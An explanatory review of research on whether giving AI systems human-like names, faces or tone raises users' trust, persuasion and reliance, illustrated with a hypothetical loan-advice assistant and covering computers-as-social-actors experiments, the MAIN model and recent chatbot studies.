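# Does making AI seem human raise trust, persuasion and willingness to follow its recommendations?

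## What is being claimed, and how it can be tested

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. People do this with pets, cars and storms, and makers of AI systems often encourage it by giving a product a first name, a face, a voice or the ability to make small talk. A common view is that the more human an AI system seems, the more people trust it, are persuaded by it and follow its recommendations. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a paper on a social platform populated by AI agents, cites extensive research in which people trusted chatbots with human-like features more and were more willing to use them. Durham University's *Should service robots look like us*, a summary for managers, reports "strong positive effects on several marketing outcomes".

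A bank might use an AI system to read loan applications and advise the loan officer who decides. In one version, the screen shows only "Recommendation: decline". In the other, the same model, with the same accuracy, gives the same advice under the name "Anna", with a photograph and a question about how the officer's morning is going. The message reads "I've been through the file and I'd turn this one down." What would have to be true for the officer to follow the advice more often when it comes from Anna?

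### The chain

The officer has to judge the system more human because of the name and the photograph. That judgement has to bring a sense of company with it. The sense of company has to make the officer more willing to depend on the advice, and the willingness has to show up in what the officer believes and decides. Written out, the claim is a chain:

human-like design → perceived human-likeness → social presence → trust → persuasion and reliance

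Researchers often state more than one step of the claim together. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, for example, holds that human-like cues can raise a chatbot's social presence and so influence users' trust.

*Human-like design* means the features a maker gives a system, here the name, the photograph and the first-person speech. *Perceived human-likeness* is how human a user judges the system to be, whatever its design. A lonely user may find a plain text box rather human, and a hurried user may find Anna hardly human at all. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, use "anthropomorphism" for the customer's perception and expressly not for the firm's design, while other writers use it for both.

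*Social presence* is the sense of dealing with a social being rather than an inanimate object. *Persuasion* is a measured change in attitude or belief after a message or conversation. *Reliance* is acting on a system's recommendation, and only behaviour counts as evidence of it, not questionnaire answers. *Overreliance* is following the recommendation when it is wrong. Many studies measure none of these and instead record *use intention*, a person's stated willingness to use a system in future. An officer could report use intention for Anna without ever having taken its advice. An *affected person* is someone about whom an AI system decides or advises, such as a loan applicant who never chose the system and may never see it.

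Each link can fail by itself. The officer may find the photograph silly and judge the system no more human than before. Or the officer may feel that someone is there and trust the advice less, because people make mistakes that the officer doesn't expect from a machine. The corresponding tendency to trust machines is called the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people assume that output is objective and unbiased because a machine produced it. If this heuristic is strong, the printed line has an authority that the advice loses when it comes from Anna.

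Describing an AI in terms that a writer considers human-like does not always raise trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people chose between paired fictional AI products, such as two legal advice tools. In each pair, one product, picked at random, had a human-like description (software that "knows" or "decides") and the other had a plain one. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. The experiment tested descriptions of products rather than products that talk, and it recorded stated trust, so it is only indirect evidence about Anna.

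The ends of the chain can also be connected by another route. Anna's message is longer than the printed line, and if it included a reason, the officer might follow it more often because of that reason alone. The connection between the ends and the links in the middle therefore need separate tests, because a result for one doesn't establish the other.

### Trust, persuasion and compliance

Trust is the hardest of these words to define. The standard definition comes from research on organisations and concerns people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not the truster can monitor or control them.

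On this definition, trust is an attitude, and people take a risk only when they act on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take that risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. An officer whose trust in Anna stays the same might therefore accept its advice on a small overdraft but ignore it on a mortgage. So a study can find that trust increased but reliance did not, if the increase was too small to lift trust above the perceived risk.

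The definition covers only a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition, which makes it hard to apply to machines. In an example from the same paper, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. An officer who acts on a printed line may likewise be taking a risk on the software, or trusting the bank that bought it, without trusting the software itself. If so, human-like design might turn that risk-taking into trust, rather than raise trust that already existed.

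Researchers also distinguish two kinds of trust in AI. *Cognitive trust* rests on judging a system competent and reliable, while *emotional trust* rests on liking it, feeling comfortable with it or feeling a bond with it. Small talk could plausibly raise emotional trust without raising cognitive trust, and it is unclear which of them an officer relies on when deciding about a loan.

Trust, persuasion and compliance can each occur without the others. Anna's message may convince the officer that an applicant's income is shaky, and the officer may approve the loan anyway because bank policy allows it. Another officer may distrust the system but decline the loan because overruling the advice requires a form and a manager's signature. Mayer and colleagues noted that control mechanisms and a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. An applicant who accepts a refusal because no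 other bank will lend has complied, but this is no evidence of trust.

Mayer and colleagues wanted to measure trust with a survey and risk-taking by observing behaviour. They thought the question "Do you trust them?" was incomplete without "to do what?". In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers for three elements of trust: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. They found that the experiments did not fully incorporate these elements, and warned that some may have measured something other than trust. A volunteer who loses nothing when an imaginary loan goes bad is not vulnerable, so their rating on a trust scale may not measure trust.

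### The computer experiments of the 1990s

The idea that people respond socially to machines comes mainly from Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University, whose research programme is called "computers are social actors". One of their experiments tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People give a kinder opinion of someone when that person asks for it than when a third party does.

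*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A desktop computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told every student that 8 answers were right and praised its own performance as a tutor. The students then rated the sessions on 21 items, including "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". Ten gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it 5.6 on the combined index, compared with 4.5 from those who answered in the other room. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported the same pattern among 30 further participants, using computers with a voice.

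In Nass and Moon (2000), *Machines and Mindlessness*, the two researchers summed up this and related experiments, on gender stereotypes, reciprocity and computer "personality". People, they concluded, apply social rules to computers mindlessly. They also argued that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results, and participants in these experiments did deny that computers warranted social treatment. (Later attempts to settle whether a sincere belief or an unthinking habit drives such responses have given mixed findings, according to University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.)

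That fits poorly with how people now use this work. The computer in the text version of the politeness experiment had almost no human-like design. It had no face, name or voice, and its text used "this computer" where a person would write "I". The students did not think they were dealing with a person, but they still responded socially. The result supports the view that people can be social towards machines, but it is not evidence that they respond more socially to a more human-looking machine, which the claim about Anna requires.

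Another experiment in the series came closer to measuring reliance. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 objects by their value for survival in a desert, exchanged views with a computer about each object, and then ranked them again. The computer's ranking rearranged each student's own by a fixed rule (the object a student put second came fifth, for example), so it disagreed equally with everyone. Students who were told they would share an evaluation with the computer moved their final rankings closer to the computer's than the others did, by roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation. Other students were told they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and this label made no detectable difference to their rankings.

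The politeness result has not held up. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, leaving out the paper condition, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. There are other possible explanations, some of which Heyselaar raises. Participants today may assume that all computers share data, and so have been polite in both rooms, or the original experiment's ten students per group may have been too few. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and send much richer social cues. That may be right, but only experiments with chatbots can confirm it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the old experiments typically involved a single session with a computer following fixed rules,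 whereas current systems are personalised and keep track of earlier exchanges.

### Reading the numbers

One standard measure in studies of systems like Anna is *correlation*, which describes how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 between perceived human-likeness and trust leaves 91% of the variation in trust unaccounted for.

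A *standardised difference*, written *d*, compares two groups. It is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect in the original politeness experiment was about 1.6, twice the threshold for large, while the effect in Heyselaar's replication was −0.03.

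A *95% confidence interval* shows how far off an estimate could be by chance, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions. The interval is about 0.6 to 2.6 for the original experiment and about −0.4 to 0.3 for the replication. These do not overlap, so chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the gap by themselves. Small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking, which would inflate the original estimate of 1.6. The replication is consistent with a small politeness effect, but not with one close to the original estimate.

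A meta-analysis's confidence interval describes the average effect, but readers often mistake it for the range of effects across settings. Suppose the average correlation is 0.30, with a confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.34, but the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.20. The range to expect in a new setting is then about −0.09 to 0.69. Meta-analysts call this wider range a *prediction interval* or, in a closely related version, a *credibility interval*. It is the more relevant range for a bank thinking of buying Anna, because the bank is a single setting and the effect there may be nil.

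*Mediation* analysis asks whether one thing affects another through a third. If Anna raises social presence by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of social presence raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations, then Anna raises trust by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations through social presence. The rest of Anna's total effect on trust does not pass through social presence. Because the effects multiply, they can become small over a long chain. If design affects reliance only through a chain of four links of 0.5 each, its effect on reliance is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If there are other routes, even the direction of the relationship is uncertain. For example, if perceived human-likeness and trust correlate at 0.5, and trust and reliance also correlate at 0.5, the correlation between perceived human-likeness and reliance can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

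Much of the evidence consists of correlations between two answers on the same questionnaire, which is weak evidence of causation. Someone who enjoys gadgets, or is in a good mood, will tend to rate a chatbot as both more human and more trustworthy. The causation may also be reversed, with people coming to like a system because it proved useful and only then describing it in human terms. The questions may also overlap. In the desert experiment, the scale for "openness to influence" included an item on trust in the computer's information, so a correlation between that scale and a trust scale would partly be a correlation of trust with itself. Nass and colleagues conceded in a footnote that one could read all their scales as measuring liking or disliking, though their own analysis pointed to distinct attitudes.

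A randomised comparison avoids most of this. If a coin toss decides whether each officer gets Anna or the printed line, then mood, experience and fondness for gadgets will differ between the groups only by chance. If the Anna group then follows more recommendations, the design caused it. Randomising does not establish mediation, however, because nobody can assign social presence to the officers. The link between social presence and trust is still a correlation, with the usual weaknesses.

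People who defend the claim mostly cite three works, which provide very different kinds of evidence. A theoretical chapter by the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar (2008) proposes mental shortcuts by which a technology's features lead people to find its content credible. *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Glikson and Woolley, 2020) is a narrative review that describes and interprets about twenty years of research without pooling the studies' figures. Blut and colleagues pool results from 108 samples and 11,053 people in a meta-analysis, with intention to use the technology as the central outcome.

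## Human-like design and the perception of human-likeness

Whether a loan officer sees anything human in Anna depends on the officer as well as on the bank's design. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes to explain why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others. Researchers still start from this theory.

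One is knowledge about humans. People have a lot of it, partly from being human themselves, and they apply it to other things when something brings it to mind and it seems to fit. Eyes or a voice can be enough to bring humans to mind, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research. Anna's photograph and first-person speech would work this way.

People also anthropomorphize because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. When something behaves in a puzzling way, attributing intentions to it offers some explanation. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. If Anna approved one applicant and declined another with nearly the same finances, the officer might wonder what it had against the second.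 The system would then seem more human but presumably less competent, so perceived human-likeness would rise while cognitive trust fell.

The last cause is loneliness. People who feel cut off from others look for social contact elsewhere, so the theory predicts that they will more readily see human qualities in a machine.

The bank chooses the photograph but has little control over how lonely its officers are. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) illustrates the gap between design and perception with a robot that has eyes and moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker may think the robot is frightened and another that it is polite, while the designer may not attribute any human qualities to it.

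### Measuring perceived human-likeness

The simplest way to measure perceived human-likeness is to ask people to rate it, typically on a five-point scale from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". Researchers also measure it indirectly, with questionnaires about whether the system has particular traits that people associate with humans.

Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, examined direct and indirect questions about the human-likeness of text chatbots, using answers from 373 participants. They distinguished human-likeness in appearance, capacity and personality. Their analysis divided capacity into four parts (feeling and desiring, communicating, choosing, and thinking) and personality into competence, warmth and morality. Someone could well rate a customer-service chatbot as very human in its ability to communicate but not at all human in its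 ability to feel. They conclude that researchers should use direct and indirect questions together, because neither replaces the other.

Competence is an awkward item on that list because it is also part of cognitive trust. A study that counts competence towards human-likeness will tend to find a link between human-likeness and trust, even if names and faces have no effect. Some instruments overlap with trust even more. Phillips and de Visser list a ten-item measure of people's responses to AI agents that includes trust as one of five components of its anthropomorphism score. They also note that the anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaire, which is common in robotics, mixes questions about how human a robot looks with questions about what people attribute to it.

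It is also possible to score the system's language without asking users anything. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, did this with a measure called HumT, which uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text sounds as if a person said it:

HumT = log [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) ]

Here P is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the words. "Hello!" gets a positive score because GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". Computer code gets a negative score. As a check, four people labelled samples of text as human-like or not. They agreed substantially, and the texts they labelled human-like had higher scores on average.

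HumT measures a rather specific tone. In text from language models, it correlated at 0.87 with a similar score for social closeness and at −0.80 with one for social status, so a high-scoring answer sounds like a friend or a junior assistant. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, which gives a lot of weight to opening pleasantries.

Cheng and colleagues then examined whether users like this tone, using more than 400,000 examples from existing datasets. Most examples recorded which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. The preferred answers were less human-like on average. The largest gap, only about 4%, was in PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. For greetings, the preferred answers were more human-like, but chance could explain that difference.

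These comparisons do not isolate tone. The two answers often came from different models, and a better model may be both more accurate and less chatty. Cheng and colleagues came closer by training a version of one model to sound less human and comparing its answers with the original's on 500 prompts. Annotators preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the original "friendly", while others disliked an AI implying that it was sorry. The experiment does not show that people prefer a less human tone, nor does it support the idea that they prefer a more human one.

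Different measures can also rank the same systems in opposite orders. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) divide human-like cues into how a system looks, talks, acts and seems to think. Even cues about how a system talks can conflict. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four language models 690 invented requests to judge everyday quarrels, such as those with a partner or coworker. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average HumT score and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, but Gemini used words such as "I" and "we" in 84% of its answers, compared with only 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Which of the two is more human-like depends on whether a researcher measures warmth or counts pronouns, so two studies of "human-like chatbots" may have tested nearly opposite things.

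### An experiment across countries

The best direct test of the first link comes from Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They ran two studies with 3,500 people in all, who talked to a working chatbot in their own language and knew that it was one. (Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. They have published their data.)

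The first study did not vary the design. In it, 1,100 people in ten countries each spent at least four minutes talking to GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% then rated it somewhat or completely human-like. On the five-point scale, the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

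The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When people rated the chatbot's consciousness on a scale, 75% rated it as conscious. When they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers and even the human coders who checked it often disagreed. But sorting errors could hardly explain a gap between 75% and 0.5%. Many people probably had no view about the chatbot's consciousness until they had to rate it.

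For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot:

- **Design characteristics.** In the more human version the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name ("Alex" in English), wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the less human version it had a robot emoji and gave quick replies in a neutral, consistent style.
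- **Conversational sociability.** In the more human version the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the less human version it kept to facts and the task.

People who got the most human-like version of the chatbot rated it 0.39 points higher on the five-point human-likeness scale than people who got the least human-like one (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). The design characteristics alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18, so the two effects seem to add up. The combined effect is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is between small and medium. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, intelligence and consciousness did not detectably change.

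According to the paper's summary, human-like design raised anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled. The country results are less clear, since the increase was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This doesn't show that culture blocked the effect in the other three, because with about 100 people per version in each country, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would reach significance only about 60% of the time. If the effect were that size in every country, three or four of the six results would be expected to be significant, which is consistent with the three observed.

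The researchers used a game to measure trust by behaviour. Each participant had 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. Sending points therefore made the participant vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human version as to the least human one (*d* = 0.002), and a further test ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Stated trust did not rise significantly in the whole sample either. People did send more messages to the more human chatbot (*d* = 0.25), and a company that tracked only usage could easily mistake this greater engagement for a gain in trust.

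Results differed between countries. Brazilians who talked to more humanlike versions said they trusted the chatbot more, were more inclined to use it again and were more likely to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, people whose chatbot had the name, the emoji and the informal style without the added warmth reported trusting it less, being less inclined to use it again and seeing it less as a friend.

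These country differences are weak evidence, much weaker than the finding for the whole sample. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call them exploratory. They compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if design had no effect.

### Why trust did not follow

People found the chatbot more human, but no more competent and no closer to their own goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why they didn't trust it more. On this view, human-likeness raises trust only when people also see competence and shared goals.

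The suggestion fits the ratings, but the study could not test whether making the chatbot seem more competent would have raised trust, because no version was designed that way. A proper test would vary human-like design and accuracy separately to see whether design matters more when the system is accurate.

The explanation also fits the game badly. Participants learned that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. A competent player with that aim would keep everything, so participants who thought the chatbot competent would have reason to send less. The game seems to measure whether people expect generosity. Competence matters more to whether the chatbot's information is correct, which the researchers also asked about, or whether a loan officer should accept Anna's view of an applicant.

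The explanation also doesn't account for the drop in trust in Japan, because unchanged competence should leave trust unchanged. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation: people in Japan are used to human-like machines, expect more of them and notice inauthenticity. This would produce an "uncanny valley", a drop in liking for machines that come close to seeming human but fall short. But the more human versions did not detectably raise perceived human-likeness in Japan, so it is unclear whether people there felt the chatbot was close to seeming human. The paper's introduction also cites Japanese traditions that attribute spirit to objects as a reason to expect more openness to human-like AI. Culture is a weak explanation if it can account for either result. Casual language and emojis from a stranger may just seem rude in Japanese, or the drop in trust may be due to chance.

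People's stated preferences differ from these findings. In the first study, 76% said they would prefer an AI system more human-like than the one they had just used. Cheng and colleagues found that people choosing between actual answers slightly preferred the less human-like ones. The settings differ, since the first group had held a conversation and the second was mostly comparing single answers in English. Still, a stated wish for a more human-like AI is poor evidence of how people will respond to one.

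### Describing a system in human terms

Makers and journalists can also make a system seem human by describing it in human terms. The bank might leave the printed line unchanged but tell its officers that the software "understands" applicants. Critics of such language often assume it leads people to expect too much of AI.

In an early test of the assumption that human-like descriptions raise trust, Inie and colleagues found that they made no overall difference to stated trust. Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 51% of about 5,000 choices. The human-like wording did better, however, for recommender systems and personal assistants. With two legal advice tools, people trusted "JurisDecide" more when the description was human-like and "Judy" more when it was plain. A product with a person's name may gain little from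 more human language, though one pair of products can't establish that.

A result like this can mean either that the data are too few or too noisy to show an effect, or that they fit the absence of an effect better than its presence. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between the two. Here, there were enough choices to give a fairly narrow estimate. If the choices are treated as independent, the range for the true share is roughly 49.6% to 52.4%, which is consistent with a slight preference but not a strong one.

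Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, designed their analysis around this distinction. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read a seven- or eight-page packet of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the packets used human-like wording. For example, readers of one packet were told that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while readers of its counterpart were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

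For each of 13 outcomes, Hou and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. By convention, a factor of 3 is moderate evidence, and a factor near 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect for seven outcomes, was inconclusive for five, and weakly favoured an effect for one, which was whether AI will match human teachers. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, but the results changed little when they varied that assumption.

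A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, so one reading session can shift at least some of these opinions. This does not prove the questions could detect a small shift, because a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons is a much stronger intervention than a change of verb.

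This experiment measured opinions about AI in general, not trust in a particular system. Its closest measure of perceived human-likeness was a writing task in which people described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Among those who had read about language models, people whose articles used human-like wording did not use more of it in their own descriptions, and the Bayes factor of 18 is strong evidence of no difference. Hou and colleagues leave open that years of such language might have an effect that one sitting does not.

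A more explicit message had a clearer effect on perception. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

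The companion video raised the average rating of mental capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It also raised direct ratings of human-likeness from 2.15 to 2.62. The increase in mental capacity ratings persisted when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video. They repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new people and found the same pattern. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of their articles, while the companion video made a different claim about what language models are, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

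Trust did not rise with human-likeness here either. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in language models' output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. Ratings from the machine group and the group with no video fell between the two.

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, which include reasoning, knowing things and intelligence, from 4.47 to 5.00. People who watched it saw the system as more human and more intelligent, but trusted it less than people who had heard it called a tool. This counts somewhat against the view that human-likeness raises trust when people also see competence. However, reasoning ability is not the same as reliability, and the tool video explained what language models are good for, which may have raised trust by itself.

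In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues also measured reliance. People answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented AI system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted themselves. Their final answers matched Theta's 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% after no video, with no significant difference between the groups. The machine video did make people more careful when Theta contradicted itself. They agreed with those answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Using Theta also weakened the companion video's effect, as people who watched it and then answered the questions rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than those who only watched it.

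## Social presence and the belief that machines are objective

People who watched the video presenting language models as companions saw them as more human, but trusted them less, than people who watched the video presenting them as tools. Writers who expect the opposite often cite Sundar's book chapter *The MAIN Model* (2008), but it also gives a reason to expect this result. It suggests that people may trust a source more when it seems like a machine, because they believe machines are objective.

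Sundar is the chapter's only author, although some later works cite it as "Sundar et al." He wrote it for a book on young people and the credibility of digital media, so its examples include iPods, MySpace and Google News. The chapter is theoretical and draws on earlier experiments, many from his own laboratory at Penn State University. He qualifies most of his predictions with "may" or "likely".

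### From a feature to a judgement

Sundar starts from the difficulty of knowing where online information comes from. A friend's email might repeat a post in a newsgroup, which someone copied from a newspaper's website, which took it from a wire service. Few people will weigh up all those sources, so they use mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. The MAIN model describes how a technology sets these shortcuts off:

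affordance → cue → heuristic → quality → credibility

An *affordance* is something that a technology lets people do, such as exchange messages with an online shop. It provides a *cue*, perhaps an invitation to chat with a customer-service agent. The cue triggers a *heuristic*, in this case a rule of thumb about good service. The shopper infers that a shop with good service also has good information, which is a judgement of *quality*, and therefore finds the site credible without needing to check the information.

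Sundar groups affordances into four kinds, whose initials give the model its name:

- *Modality* is the form of the content, such as text, sound, pictures or video.
- *Agency* is who or what appears to be the source, such as an editor, other users or the computer itself.
- *Interactivity* is how far the technology responds to what the user does.
- *Navigability* is how the technology helps the user find a way around, through links, menus and search results.

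Anna's photograph and first-person speech are mainly cues about agency, because they make the source of the advice look like a colleague. Such cues work only if the user notices them, and if the rule of thumb comes readily to mind and seems relevant to the decision. A loan officer who ignores Anna's small talk, or sees no connection between friendliness and credit risk, has no reason to rate the advice differently.

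One feature can also trigger mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that have opposite effects on credibility. Video may seem more credible than text because people trust what they can see (the "realism" heuristic), or less credible because it looks flashy but insubstantial (the "bells-and-whistles" heuristic). Sundar lists more than two dozen heuristics, calls the list incomplete, and rejects the idea that adding features always raises credibility. This makes the model realistic but hard to refute, because a researcher can cite a heuristic to explain either result. A fair test has to name the heuristic in advance and measure it. Sundar considers this relatively simple because people know these rules and can report them, but he also writes that people are often unaware of using a heuristic and just feel that a message is credible.

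### The computer as news editor

Sundar's evidence for the machine heuristic is an experiment he and Nass published in 2001. Participants all rated the same online news stories but were led to believe that different sources had chosen them: news editors, other users, the participants themselves or the computer. They rated the stories' quality higher when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar thinks this was because people assumed a machine would choose without ideological bias.

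The computer did not get the highest ratings, though. Participants liked the stories more, and thought they were better, when they believed other users had chosen them than when they believed editors or they themselves had. Sundar attributes this to a "bandwagon" heuristic, in which people treat popularity as a sign of quality.

Both explanations are Sundar's interpretation of the ratings. A reader who thought editors were biased could have preferred the computer's choice without believing that machines in general are objective. Yang and Sundar published a scale for measuring the machine heuristic in 2024, according to Sundar's CV at Penn State, so newer studies can measure the belief directly. The experiment varied only the supposed source of the selection. It did not compare a plain computer with one that had a name or a face, so it can't show how making a computer seem more human affects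 the machine heuristic.

### When a human-like look helps and when it hurts

Sundar makes a prediction about human-like interfaces that most citations of his chapter leave out. He argues that an interface that looks like a machine may lead people to assume it is objective, and that a human-like look is likely to weaken that assumption. The human-like look can instead trigger the *social presence heuristic*, in which social presence makes the content more credible.

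Sundar suggests that the two heuristics may "toggle", with the one that adds more credibility depending on the type of content. The machine heuristic helps a system that selects news, while social presence might help with "socioemotional" content. His example is Ramona, an online chatbot of the time with a human-like appearance, which was very successful at getting people with little or no experience of it to trust it and disclose personal information.

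Someone who tells a grief-support chatbot that they did not visit their father before he died will believe the reply if they feel understood, and they are unlikely to care whether it is objective. A name, a gentle tone and a question about the father are all cues for social presence. The same advice in a numbered list under the heading "Output" would be a cue for the machine heuristic, which does not help in this case.

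A loan officer using the bank's credit-scoring tool wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and knows that human assessors have moods, favourites and prejudices. A score on its own suggests that none of these affected the assessment. If Anna presents the same score with "I'd turn this one down", the officer may suspect that one of them did. The added warmth does little to help the officer judge whether the applicant will repay.

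Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a human-like look raises social presence by 0.4 standard deviations and lowers perceived objectivity by 0.3. For the grief chatbot, each standard deviation of social presence adds 0.6 to credibility and each standard deviation of objectivity adds 0.1, so the net effect on credibility is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.21. For the credit tool, the weights are reversed, so the net effect is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.14. Researchers who averaged the two would find an effect of only 0.035 and might conclude that human-like design makes no difference.

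In this calculation, people can hold both impressions at once, whereas "toggle" suggests that one displaces the other. The chapter has no evidence on which is right, but an officer could well find Anna both pleasant and impartial. Most real systems also deal with more than one kind of content. The grieving user may go on to ask whether sleeping pills are safe with another medicine, and the chatbot's comforting warmth doesn't indicate whether its answer is correct.

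How objective a model seems doesn't show how accurate it is. A credit model trained on a bank's prejudiced past decisions can seem as objective as a fair one. If a human-like appearance leads a loan officer to question the prejudiced model, it is better that the officer trusts it less.

A direct test of Sundar's idea would compare human-like and machine-like versions of the same system on emotional and factual content, to see whether people find a different version more credible for each. Choi, Lee and Kim (2009) came fairly close in *The Influence of Social Presence on Evaluating Personalized Recommender Systems*. They varied the social presence of a system that recommended both hedonic products (for pleasure) and utilitarian ones (for practical use). More social presence raised trust in the system and the intention to use it again, but the gain in intention was smaller for utilitarian products.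 Sundar's idea suggests a difference in this direction, but his warning about lost objectivity would lead one to expect a loss somewhere, not just a smaller gain.

### Social presence as the link to trust

Other experiments with shopping assistants support the link from human-like design to social presence to trust. In *Evaluating Anthropomorphic Product Recommendation Agents*, Qiu and Benbasat (2009) ran a laboratory experiment with software that advises online shoppers. A humanoid figure and a human voice both increased social presence. Greater social presence was associated with more trust in the software, more enjoyment and, ultimately, a stronger intention to use it as a decision aid.

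*Designing social interactions with animated avatars and speech output*, Qiu's 2006 doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which software appeared with or without a humanoid figure and communicated by text, synthetic voice or human voice. The figure raised social presence, enjoyment and belief in the software's competence. The human voice produced more social presence and enjoyment than text or the synthetic voice. Synthetic voices have improved greatly since 2006, so the human voice's advantage over them may no longer hold.

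Qiu's humanoid figure made the software seem more competent as well as more present, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no increase in perceived competence or trust with their chatbot. Together, these results are consistent with the suggestion that human-likeness raises trust only when people also see competence, though a shopping assistant from 2006 and a modern chatbot differ in many other ways.

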